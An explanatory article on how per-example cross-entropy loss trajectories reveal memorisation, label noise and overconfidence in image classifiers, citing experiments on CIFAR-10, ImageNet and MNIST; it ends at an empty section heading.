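# Cross-entropy loss over training as a signal of memorisation in neural classifiers

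## What is a loss trajectory, and what does it mean to memorise an example?

A neural classifier is a program that assigns an input, most often an image, to one class from a fixed list. It learns from a training set of examples, each an input paired with a label. The training algorithm makes many small changes to the classifier's adjustable numbers, called weights. Each change is meant to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier's output fits the labels. An epoch is one pass over the whole training set, and image classifiers commonly train for tens or hundreds of epochs.

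An example's loss trajectory is the sequence of its losses during training, one value per epoch. People usually watch the average loss over all examples, but individual losses behave very differently. A clear photograph of a frog may reach a loss near zero within a few epochs, while a frog of an odd colour, or a frog that somebody labelled "truck", keeps a high loss for most of the training. Researchers use trajectories to look for memorised examples, which are roughly those whose labels the network reproduces but would not have predicted from the rest of the data. How well this works depends on the definition of "memorise", and the literature uses several that do not always agree.

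### Cross-entropy and the margin

For each input the network puts out one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits z(1), …, z(K) into probabilities that are positive and add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The network's prediction is the class with the highest logit. The cross-entropy loss on an example with label y is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label:

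loss = −ln p(y)

In a ten-class problem, an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so loss trajectories start near 2.303. A probability of 0.9 on the label gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.605. The loss cannot go below zero but has no upper limit, so a few examples can strongly affect an average. An image with a label probability of 0.0001 contributes 9.21, about as much as 87 images at 0.9.

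The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits shows how strongly each example affects the network. The loss is −z(y) plus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. The derivative of that logarithm with respect to z(k) is p(k), so the derivative of the loss is p(k) − 1 for the label and p(k) for every other class. In vector form, this is the predicted probabilities minus the "one-hot" label, a list with a 1 at the label and 0 elsewhere. At the start of a ten-class problem, the label's logit has a gradient of −0.9 and each of the others has +0.1. Once the label has a probability of 0.99, its gradient has shrunk to −0.01. Well-fitted examples therefore have little further effect on the network, while badly fitted ones keep close to their full effect. The formula does not depend on whether the label is correct, so a frog labelled "truck" pushes the prediction towards "truck" just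 as a real truck would.

A related quantity is the margin m, the logit of the given label minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it does not. Dividing through by exp(z(y)) gives the loss as ln(1 + the sum of exp(z(j) − z(y)) over the K − 1 other classes). The largest term in that sum is exp(−m), and each of the others lies between zero and exp(−m). Hence

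ln(1 + exp(−m)) ≤ loss ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1) exp(−m))

With ten classes and a margin of zero, the loss can be anywhere from 0.693 to 2.303. The prediction is therefore always correct when the loss is below 0.693 and always wrong when it is above 2.303, but it can be either in between. At a margin of 5, the loss is between 0.007 and 0.059. Loss and margin give much the same information about a single example, but the loss compresses large positive margins into a narrow range just above zero.

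### Recording a trajectory

Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, define an example's "loss trace" as the list of its losses under the network before training and after each epoch.

Training already computes each example's loss. The program takes a batch of perhaps 256 examples, averages their losses, and changes the weights to lower the average. Researchers can record trajectories by saving the individual losses before they are averaged. For 25,000 images over 100 epochs, this produces 2.5 million numbers, which take up only about ten megabytes. Alternatively, they can pause after each epoch and run the whole training set through the network again in a separate forward pass, with the weights fixed.

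These two methods give somewhat different numbers, partly because the weights change within an epoch. With 25,000 images in batches of 256, an epoch has 98 steps. The loss for an image in the first batch comes from the weights at the end of the previous epoch, while the loss for an image in the last batch comes from weights 97 steps later. The order changes at random each epoch, which adds some noise to every trajectory. The kept losses also lag behind the end-of-epoch ones, most noticeably early in training, when losses are falling fast.

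Augmentation adds a second difference. Most image training uses randomly altered copies, for instance mirrored or shifted by a few pixels, so a kept loss is the loss on that epoch's altered copy. If the shift cuts off half the frog, the trajectory has a bump that mostly reflects the shift rather than the original image. A separate pass can use the original image every time. It can also switch off components such as dropout, which disables random units only during training.

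Pollock and colleagues timed the options on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using one A100 graphics processor. Normal training took 20.86 seconds per epoch. Keeping the losses raised this to 21.08 seconds, well within the variation between epochs, so the word "free" in their title suits this method. An extra forward pass raised it to 24.84 seconds, about a fifth more. Their main experiments used the slower method, because they trained on mirrored and shifted images but took the losses on the unaltered images after each epoch. Adding a fifth to one training run is still very little compared with the hundreds or thousands of runs that the alternatives below require.

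Three CIFAR-10 frog images from the same study show how loss trajectories can differ even when final losses are similar. The loss of a typical frog fell quickly and stayed low. The loss of an unusually coloured frog was noisy and fairly high until about epoch 70, then also dropped close to zero. Another atypical frog started with a higher loss, which fell but never got as low as the other two. The final loss alone would not separate the typical frog from the oddly coloured one. In *Towards Memorization Estimation*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) plot a similar contrast between easy and hard peacocks in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and propose adding up an example's losses over training into one number, the cumulative sample loss.

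### Feldman's memorisation score

The most widely used definition of memorisation compares networks trained with an example to networks trained without it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced it, to Feldman's knowledge as the first formal definition of label memorisation. For a training set S and its i-th example, with input x and label y, the score is

mem(i) = Pr[h(x) = y, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(x) = y, with h trained on S without example i]

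where h is the trained classifier and the probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. If networks that trained on an image predict its label 99 times in 100, and networks that did not train on it predict the label 19 times in 100, the score is 0.80. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised above some fixed value such as 0.5.

The first probability is usually close to 1, because large networks fit nearly everything they train on, so examples differ mainly in the second. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning*, study the second probability by itself and call it the consistency score. It is how often networks classify an example correctly when it is absent from their training set. When the first probability is exactly 1, Feldman's score is 1 minus the consistency score. Feldman's score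 then measures how poorly the rest of the data predicts the example's label, so it depends on the example, the other training data and the training method.

Computing the score directly is infeasible for datasets of realistic size. Estimating one example's score with standard deviation σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs without that example, and each example needs its own set of runs. For 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is about five million runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) avoided this by using the same networks for all examples. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so about 70% of the networks had trained on any given example and 30% had not. The estimate is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that example. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has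 100 classes. For 4,000 networks, the error bound they prove gives a typical error of at most about 0.035 per example.

Strictly, this estimates a slightly different quantity, the average score an example would have in a random training set 70% as large. Feldman and Zhang also tried training one full network and then retraining only its last layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 CIFAR-100 examples with a score above 0.25, where full retraining had found 18,099. Most of the memorisation happens in the layers before the last, so retraining only the last layer misses it. Five years later, *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) still describes the original method as computationally prohibitive and runs its experiments on substitutes that need less compute. Loss trajectories are appealing largely because the original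 method needs so much compute.

Some papers use loss instead of correct predictions, defining the score as the average loss on an example for models trained without it minus the average for models trained with it. These scores can exceed 1, so readers cannot compare them directly with Feldman's, and a few extreme losses can dominate their average. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), which uses plain training loss as its main measure of memorisation, also reports scores of this kind from 100 models trained on random 80% subsets. For its rare images containing the digit 9, the average score was 2.41, with a standard deviation of 7.54 and a maximum of 80.38.

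### False labels and traces of membership

A simpler approach is to plant labels that are known to be false and see whether the network fits them. Ravikumar and colleagues, for example, change between 1% and 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to a random other class. A model's memorised fraction is the share of falsely labelled training examples for which it predicts the false label. A network that fits a randomly chosen false label has almost certainly memorised it, since the other images give no reason to call that particular frog a truck. Feldman cites an extreme case from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. On ImageNet with completely random labels, a standard network got only 9% of its training examples wrong, but 99.9% of new ones. Fitting the mistakes of human annotators is weaker evidence of memorisation. If annotators regularly take one kind of crab for a spider, the network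 can learn the mistake as a pattern and fit each instance without memorising it in Feldman's sense.

Privacy researchers ask whether anyone could tell from a model's behaviour that a particular example was in its training set. They call this membership inference, and they call examples in the training set members and all others non-members. By this standard, an example is memorised if training on it changes how the model behaves on it, even if the prediction stays the same. Suppose networks give an image's label a probability of 0.75 when they haven't trained on the image and 0.99 when they have. They classify it correctly both times, so Feldman's score is zero, but the loss falls from 0.288 to 0.010, and an attacker may be able to use that difference. LiRA, the strongest common attack, compares a model's output on an example with the outputs of many reference models. LT-IQR, the measure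 that Pollock and colleagues compute from the loss trajectory, is an attempt to predict where LiRA will succeed without training any reference models.

### Two cases where the meanings disagree

A training set might contain only one orange frog, correctly labelled. Networks trained on that image classify it as a frog, but networks trained without it usually misclassify it. Feldman's score for the image is therefore close to 1, and the large change in loss also exposes it to membership inference. A count of fitted false labels excludes the image because its label is correct. A method that is good at finding planted label errors could still miss this memorised example or report it as an error.

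Near-duplicates cause a different problem, because training on either picture can lower the loss on both. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 networks on subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured how much each training image lowered the loss on itself and on every other image. For one image, its own presence in the training set had an influence of 0.6680, and the presence of an almost identical picture had an influence of 0.6681.

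When a training set contains two copies of a picture, removing one hardly changes the prediction for it, so Feldman's score is close to zero for each copy, even if no network could get the picture right with both copies removed. The same is true if an annotator gave both copies the same false label, although the network is then fitting two false labels. The result of a membership test depends on the reference models used for comparison. If they were trained on the other copy, the test shows almost nothing about whether this one was in the training set. Reference models trained on neither copy make the picture look like a member, even if only the other copy was in the training set.

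Feldman and Zhang's shared networks reduce the effect but do not remove it. About 70% of the networks that did not train on one copy of a picture trained on the other, so a picture that would score 1 without a duplicate scores about 0.3.

A low self-influence or leave-out score shows only that a particular copy of an example made little difference, and the model may still have retained its content. Meeus and colleagues trained a small language model on questions and answers, some of which appeared in five slightly different versions. Records with these near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique ones (0.495 against 1.410, measured in loss), yet the model's answers to those questions overlapped with the true answers about five times as much. Among some 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports a correlation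 of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the leave-out score.

### Memorising an example and overfitting a model

Overfitting is a property of a whole model, while memorisation concerns single examples. A model overfits when it does better on its training set than on new data. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, defined here as the average test loss minus the average training loss. Feldman showed that the memorisation score, averaged over the training set, equals the generalisation gap in expectation over the draw of that set, if the gap is measured in accuracy rather than loss.

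Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks reached 72.3% accuracy on test images. If they fitted their training images almost perfectly, the gap between training and test accuracy, and therefore the average memorisation score, must be near 0.28. The average would be the same if 28% of the images scored 1 and the rest 0, or if every image scored 0.28. The gap measures the total amount of memorisation in this sense but doesn't show which examples account for it, which is why examples need to be examined individually.

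A perfect fit on the training set does not prove memorisation either. Jiang and colleagues describe a linear classifier on two well-separated clusters that fits every point but has memorised none, since training on the other points in the cluster would have produced the same prediction. A network can also memorise most of its training set without fitting all of it, as the ImageNet network with random labels did while still getting 9% wrong.

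Memorisation can also be useful. Feldman argues that real data has a long tail of rare kinds of image that each appear only once or twice, and that a network can do well on a rare kind only by memorising the one instance it has. In a worked example with 50,000 samples from 50,000 possible kinds, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and a method that does not fit them falls about 7 percentage points short of the best achievable accuracy. Measurements on ImageNet are consistent with this argument. About 32% of its images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, and removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of images were removed at random. Feldman and Zhang inspected the high-scoring images and found a mixture of atypical images, outliers and labelling errors.

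That mixture complicates any use of trajectories. The survey *SoK* (2023), following Feldman, points out that a mislabelled example and a useful example of a rare kind are statistically indistinguishable at training time. If an image is the only one of its kind, nothing else in the data shows whether its label is right. A trajectory also normally comes from a single run in which the example was present throughout, so it does not directly show what the network would have done without that example. Only experiments can settle whether the trajectory's shape nevertheless agrees with any of the three meanings.

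Most of these experiments reduce each trajectory to a single score, rank the examples by that score, and compare the ranking with a list of examples known to be memorised in the chosen sense. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen memorised example scores higher than a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring examples that are on the list. Pollock and colleagues mostly set k to 250, which is 1% of their 25,000 training images.

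## In what order does a classifier fit typical, rare and mislabelled examples?

Typical, rare and mislabelled examples usually have different loss trajectories. In a ten-class problem, their losses all start near 2.303. A typical example's loss drops within a few epochs and stays low. A rare example's loss falls late and unevenly, as it did for the oddly coloured frog described above. A mislabelled example's loss often rises above its starting value and falls only once the network begins to memorise. Many methods for finding label errors rely on this order, which is common in image classification but depends on the data, the kind of label error and perhaps how the network is trained.

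### Random labels and shared patterns

Much of the modern work on this goes back to an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, which left no pattern to learn, and trained several standard networks with unchanged settings. Every network reached at least 99.3% accuracy on its training labels and about 10% on test images, which is chance. In the ImageNet experiment mentioned earlier, a larger network fitted up to 95.2% of more than a million random labels, depending on the safeguards against overfitting.

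When researchers trained networks on random labels, the average loss took longer to start falling than with true labels, but then fell quickly. They had expected training to fail or slow down badly. The slow start makes sense, because until a network can tell individual images apart, it can do no better with random labels than give every class the same probability, which keeps the loss at its starting value. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted every label, taking longer when more were random. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still discusses the resulting puzzle that the same networks fit true and random labels almost equally well, yet generalise from the true ones.

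In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks fit real data by brute force. They trained a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When they replaced the images with random pixels, the error rate varied between examples no more than it would by chance. Real images with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the network learned some shared patterns even when the labels were random.

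Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then declined. Over the same period, the network's decision boundaries became more intricate, meaning that tiny changes to the pixels altered the predicted class for a growing share of held-out images. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorise afterwards.

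### Why the shared patterns win at first

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains most of this. Suppose a ten-class training set contains 1,000 photographs of frogs. 800 are labelled "frog", and the other 200 are mislabelled, spread evenly over the other nine classes with about 22 in each. At the start, the network gives every class a probability of 0.1. Each correctly labelled frog then pushes the frog logit up by 0.9, and each mislabelled one pushes it down by 0.1. If the network responds to all the frogs through the same features, such as the outline of the body, these pushes add up to 800 × 0.9 − 200 × 0.1 = 700 in favour of "frog". For the truck logit, 22 images push up by 0.9 each and 978 push down by 0.1 each, which gives a net downward push of about 78.

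An update to shared features affects every image that has them, so it makes the network more confident that the 22 frogs labelled "truck" are frogs, and their losses rise.

The gradients on the shared features cancel when the network gives each of these images a probability of 0.8 for "frog" and about 0.022 for every other class. The loss is then 0.22 on a correct label and 3.81 on a false one. The network can lower the average loss further only by using details that distinguish individual photographs, such as a twig in the background. At this stage, the gradient raising the logit of an image's own label has magnitude 0.98 for each mislabelled frog and 0.2 for each correctly labelled one, so the 200 mislabelled images together contribute more (196) than the 800 correct ones (160). As the network learns the individual details, the losses on the false labels fall.

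If all the labels were random, each label would have about 100 frogs, and the initial pushes on the shared features would cancel out. That fits the slow start that Zhang and colleagues saw.

Real training is less tidy than this suggests, because the features also change and memorisation can begin before the gradients that examples share balance out. Measurements in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) nevertheless agree with the outline. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% false labels, the mislabelled examples contributed nearly as much gradient norm as all the others together throughout the first 50 epochs, although the network learned most of the false labels between epochs 10 and 30. Since their gradients were large from the start, their late fitting makes sense if those gradients at first pointed in too many different directions to have much combined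 effect.

### A proof for a linear classifier

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, called the two phases early learning and memorisation. They trained a ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, and later switched to the false labels. They also proved that the same two phases occur in a much simpler model.

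In that model, n examples come from two clusters in p dimensions, centred on v and −v, where v is a vector of length 1. Each example is its cluster's centre plus random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every dimension. With probability Δ, a label drawn at random from the two classes replaces the true one, so about Δ/2 of the labels are false. A linear classifier starts from random weights and follows gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The theorem needs three conditions:

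- n and p are both very large.
- σ is below a threshold that depends on Δ.
- The ratio p/n lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. If a fifth of the labels are false, for instance, there must be between 0.8 and 1 dimensions per example.

During an initial period, the update has a correlation of at least 1/6 with the direction that separates the clusters. The share of mislabelled examples that the classifier assigns to their true class rises from about one half to more than 99.99%. The gradient coefficients, which measure how far the predicted probability is from the given label, shrink on average for correctly labelled examples and grow for mislabelled ones. As a coefficient grows, the probability of the given label falls, so the model reproduces the initial rise in the losses of mislabelled examples. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every false label. These results hold with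 a probability that approaches 1.

A linear classifier can fit the mislabelled examples because the data have many dimensions. The noise is small in each dimension but adds up, so every example lies much farther from its cluster's centre than the two centres lie from each other. The examples therefore differ enough from one another for some flat boundary to separate them all by their given labels, including the false ones. Gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually finds such a boundary.

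Liu and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the gradients. They added a term to the loss that pulls each prediction towards the network's own earlier outputs. This term maintains the influence of correctly labelled examples on the gradient after the network has fitted them, and cancels much of the gradient from mislabelled ones. With it, the same ResNet-34 did not memorise the false labels.

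*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a proof for a two-layer convolutional network. Each input consists of one patch that indicates the class and one patch of random noise. At the end of the first stage of training, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Later, as the training loss approaches zero, it fits a fixed share of the false labels, and its test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. This bound applies to test inputs that reuse noise from the training inputs, so memorisation raises the error more than it would on ordinary test data.

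This second proof also assumes a certain balance between the strength of the class signal, the strength of the noise and the number of examples. The order can change when the signal is weaker. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses such a case, in which memorised noise already dominates the network's output by the end of the first phase. It uses an unusual training method that injects new random label flips throughout training, but the result suggests that a network learns class patterns before noise only if the class signal is strong enough.

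The learning rate also affects when a network memorises false labels. In *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021), accuracy on the false labels fell early in training. Later the network began to fit them, and a scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 75 let it memorise many more. A curve averaged over all training examples does not show whether the network is fitting correct labels or false ones. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% false labels, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) found sudden jumps in overall training accuracy, one from correctly labelled examples and another from mislabelled ones.

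### Where rare examples fit in

There is less evidence on rare examples. Researchers can plant false labels and know exactly where they are, whereas rarity is a matter of degree. Arpit and colleagues found that some examples were misclassified after one epoch from nearly every starting point. This shows that some examples are consistently learned late, but not how many of them were rare rather than ambiguous or mislabelled.

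The gradient argument suggests that updates from other frogs will also lower the loss on a photograph of an orange frog, because the frogs share a shape. Its colour may have the opposite effect, for instance if most of the orange animals in the training set are cats. Depending on which feature affects the network's predictions more early in training, the loss can fall slowly, stay flat, or even rise at first, as it would for a mislabelled image. The network has to use this one photograph to learn whatever the shared features don't explain.

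This may also be why such trajectories are noisy. The orange frog contributes to only one update per epoch. The other updates can partly undo its effect, and no similar image restores it.

Training on other images from a mislabelled image's true class usually pushes the classifier away from the wrong label, while a rare image has at least some features that support its label. The loss on the mislabelled image should therefore peak higher than the loss on the rare one before falling. But a correctly labelled frog that looks very much like a cat could have the same loss trajectory as a frog mislabelled "cat".

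### A timetable for memorisation

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They gave a fixed share of the images in each class a false label, drawn evenly from the nine wrong classes, and made ten runs at each noise level. Each run lasted 200 epochs with batches of 256 and a constant learning rate, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. After every epoch they recorded the memorised fraction and the retained fraction, which is the share of mislabelled training examples for which the network predicts the true class.

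| Share of false labels | Retained fraction at epoch 5 | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epochs at which the memorised fraction reached 10%, 50% and 90% | Memorised fraction after 200 epochs | Test accuracy, best and final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 5.6 | 11.0, 18.2, 44.2 | 97.9% | 97.3%, 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 4.9 | 12.0, 20.1, 44.5 | 98.0% | 96.5%, 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 4.1 | 11.8, 20.9, 49.8 | 97.4% | 94.8%, 43.0% |
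| 80% | 82.8% | 3.1 | 10.3, 23.2, 71.8 | 96.2% | 86.3%, 20.0% |

At epoch 5 the network had memorised at most 3% of the false labels. Even when 80% of the labels were false, it predicted the true class for most of the mislabelled images, because the true class was still the most common label for each digit. For example, 20% of the sevens were labelled "7", and only about 9% were labelled as each of the other digits. Test accuracy peaked several epochs before memorisation became noticeable, and had fallen a long way by the end of training. Predictions sometimes passed through another class before changing from the true label to the false one. With 80% of the labels false, the network predicted neither label for 36% of the mislabelled images around epoch 16.

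These figures are for predictions, but the bounds that link loss and prediction also put limits on the losses. At 20% noise, at least 96.3% of the mislabelled images had a loss above 0.693 at epoch 5, and at least 97.9% had a loss below 2.303 after 200 epochs.

A more specific estimate comes from an idealised network that has learned the classes and the noise level but nothing about individual labels. If a share ρ of the labels is false, this network would give the true class a probability of 1 − ρ and each of the nine wrong classes ρ/9. Its loss on a false label would be −ln(ρ/9), which is 3.81 at 20% noise, 3.11 at 40%, 2.71 at 60% and 2.42 at 80%. The actual networks' average confidence on the training set was 0.74 around epoch 4 at 20% noise, and 0.61 around epoch 6 at 40%. These values are close to the idealised network's 0.8 and 0.6, so the estimates are probably about right for those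 two noise levels.

All four estimates are above the starting loss of 2.303, though the last is only barely so. At 1% noise the same formula gives 6.80. The initial rise should therefore be easy to see when few labels are false and nearly invisible when many are.

The initial rise in loss on mislabelled examples also depends on the labels being wrong in different ways. In some of their runs, Baygorrea and Gomes moved each false label to the next digit, so that every mislabelled 3 became a 4. The idealised network then gives the false label a probability equal to the noise rate, ρ, and the loss is −ln ρ. At 10% noise this equals the starting loss, and at 40% it is 0.92, compared with 0.51 for a correct label. A mislabelled example would have no initial rise, because the mistake is itself a shared pattern. In the runs with 40% of such errors, the network predicted the false label for 21.0%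 of the mislabelled images after one epoch. Nearly all of this was pattern learning, since the figure would have been 19.4% even if the predictions had been unrelated to which particular images were mislabelled.

Even labels that are all false can contain a pattern. When every label came from the nine wrong classes, the network learned what each digit was not, and test accuracy ended at 0.5%, far below chance. When the labels came from all ten classes and so had no relation to the image, test accuracy was 10.1%. These labels were also harder to fit, and after 200 epochs the network had memorised 86% of them, compared with 96% when every label was wrong.

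Baygorrea and Gomes repeated the experiment with different optimisers and with Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. In every variant with evenly spread false labels, the best test epoch came earlier when more labels were false. Plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum eventually fitted at least 99.9% of the given labels, which took 113 to 122 epochs with false labels and 18 when all labels were correct. All the runs used the same small network, so these epoch numbers should not be applied to other networks, especially convolutional ones.

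### Stopping before the network memorises

Test accuracy peaks before memorisation starts, so stopping training at the right time preserves most of it. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules by how far test accuracy ended below that of the best epoch. Training for all 200 epochs left it 12.0 percentage points below at 20% noise and 66.3 at 80%. Stopping once the average training loss had fallen by less than 1% over five epochs was hardly any better, at 12.1 and 65.1 points. The average training loss keeps falling while the network memorises, and levels off only after test accuracy has dropped.

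Their own candidate stopping point was the peak of statistical complexity, averaged over the training examples. This measure is zero when a prediction is spread evenly over the classes or entirely certain, and highest in between. Stopping at the peak lost 0.2 points at 20% noise and 0.4 at 40%, but 31.0 at 60% and 60.0 at 80%. At the two higher noise levels, the peak came around epochs 20 and 32, when memorisation was well under way.

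Two established methods performed much better. One measures accuracy on held-out images whose labels contain the same kind of errors. The network cannot memorise labels it never trains on, so this accuracy drops when memorisation begins to harm its predictions. With 1,000 held-out images, this method lost at most 0.4 points up to 60% noise and 2.0 points at 80%. The other method, Label Wave, needs no held-out data. It counts how many training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops at the first minimum of that count, which falls between early learning and memorisation. In Baygorrea and Gomes's own implementation, it lost 0.1 to 0.2 points up to 60% noise and 1.1 at 80%, although heavier smoothing of the count raised the 80% figure to 5.6.

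### A case where false labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order on an arithmetic task. A two-layer network had to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a share of the labels replaced by random false ones. Training was full-batch, so each epoch was a single update using the entire training set. In the first epochs, accuracy on the false labels rose faster than accuracy on the true ones. This happened with several optimisers and for both small and large networks, and the gap was wider when there were fewer false labels.

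Their explanation starts from the gradients. Let g(c) be the summed gradient of the correctly labelled examples, g(f) that of the falsely labelled ones, and N(c) and N(f) the numbers of examples in the two groups. A small step against the total gradient lowers the average loss in each group at a rate proportional to

s(c) = g(c) · [g(c) + g(f)] / N(c)

s(f) = g(f) · [g(c) + g(f)] / N(f)

Liu and Lu found that the two gradients partly opposed each other at the start of training, but that both rates were positive. They argue that the same update can have a larger influence on each falsely labelled example because that group is small. They expect this effect to weaken or disappear in small-batch training, where successive batches contain different false labels, so an update that helps with one batch does little for the next.

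The formulas allow this outcome but do not imply it. A smaller group has a smaller N(f) to divide by, but usually a smaller summed gradient too. If the correctly labelled examples share a strong pattern, their gradients add up and s(c) becomes the larger rate, as in the frog example. Full-batch training is not enough to reverse the order either, since the linear classifier of Liu and colleagues trains on all its data at every step and still learns the true classes first.

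Modular addition lacks an easy shared pattern, because pairs with the same first number all have different correct answers. Knowing one of the two numbers therefore gives no information about the sum. A false label, however, often matches another label among the pairs that share its first number. With 30% false labels, a false label has on average about 0.5 matches among those training pairs, and a true label has about 0.15. At 5%, the figures are roughly 0.5 and 0.025. If a network at first responds to each number separately, the false labels would therefore get more support from other examples, and their advantage would be greatest when they are few, as Liu and Lu observed. On this reading, the network still fits the easiest shared patterns first, but in this task those patterns favour the false labels.

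Liu and Lu also report the reversed order on MNIST, which would matter more for image classifiers. After one full-batch update with 5% false labels, a three-layer network matched 10.87% of the false labels and 2.86% of the true ones. After the second update, it matched 6.47% and 46.29%. The first pair of figures would be expected without any memorisation. A network that predicts the true class for 2.86% of the images is wrong on the other 97.14%, so false labels drawn evenly from the nine wrong classes would match its predictions by chance in 97.14 / 9 = 10.8% of cases. The result at 20% noise, 10.75% against an expected 10.8%, has the same explanation.

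That does not affect the arithmetic result, because with 113 classes chance matches stay below 1%. The result shows that an early fall in loss does not prove a label is correct, and that the usual order depends on the true labels having a pattern the network can find quickly. Photographs with scattered label errors normally meet this condition, and experiments on them consistently show that the network fits false labels late.

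## Why can test loss rise while training loss falls and accuracy holds?

In many runs, test loss rises while test accuracy holds steady or even improves. This happens mostly because the network becomes more confident about everything, including the test images it gets wrong, and cross-entropy sets no upper limit on the loss from a confident error. Memorising false labels can also raise test loss, but it usually lowers test accuracy too. Both can happen in the same run, and the average loss curves alone are not enough to distinguish them.

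### Cross-entropy has no finite minimum on separated data

A classifier has separated its training set when every training example has a positive margin. With two classes, the loss on an example with margin m is ln(1 + exp(−m)), which is always positive and shrinks as m grows. If a linear classifier has separated its training set, doubling all its weights doubles every margin, which lowers every training loss without changing any prediction. Doubling them again lowers the losses further, so no finite set of weights minimises the training loss, and gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights for as long as it runs.

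A single example shows how fast this happens. At a large margin the loss is about exp(−m), and so is the size of its gradient. With small steps and a suitable unit of time, the margin then grows at the rate

dm/dt = exp(−m)

The solution for the margin is m = ln(t + constant), which makes the loss about 1/t. The margin never stops growing, but its growth slows as the gradient driving it shrinks toward zero.

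In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the corresponding result for whole datasets. After t steps of gradient descent with a small enough step size, a linear classifier on separable data has the weights

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of ŵ gives the widest gap between the classes. An example with margin a under ŵ has a margin of about a ln t after t steps, so its loss is about t^(−a), up to a constant factor. The training examples nearest the boundary have a = 1 and account for most of the average loss, which falls like 1/t. After 1,000 steps, the loss on one of them is on the order of 0.001, while the loss on an example with a = 2 is near one millionth. Each example's loss therefore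 keeps falling long after the classifier has fitted it.

For a test point that ŵ misclassifies, a is negative and the loss grows like |a| ln t. With a = −0.5, the loss is about 3.5 after 1,000 steps and 6.9 after a million. One such point is enough to make the average test loss grow without limit, because the losses on correctly classified points cannot fall below zero to offset it. The direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ slowly, with the difference shrinking about as fast as 1/ln t, so test error may keep improving even when the training loss is tiny. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using the error on held-out data, not the loss, to decide when to stop training.

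### Ten test points

For example, a two-class classifier might have a margin of +2 on nine of ten test points and −1 on the tenth. Multiplying all its scores by a factor c imitates the growth of its weights.

| c | Loss at margin +2 | Loss at margin −1 | Mean test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 1.313 | 0.246 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.018 | 2.127 | 0.229 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 4.018 | 0.402 | 90% |
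| 8 | 0.0000001 | 8.000 | 0.800 | 90% |

Training points with a margin of +2 have the losses in the second column, so the training loss falls from 0.127 to almost zero. The test loss also falls at first, because the total loss on the nine correct points falls by more than the loss on the one error rises. It reaches its minimum of 0.214 at c ≈ 1.52. Beyond that, the loss on the correct points is too small to fall much further, while the loss on the error rises by almost 1 for each unit of c. At c = 8 the mean test loss is more than three times its starting value, although the classifier's predictions are all unchanged.

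### How far this carries over to deep networks

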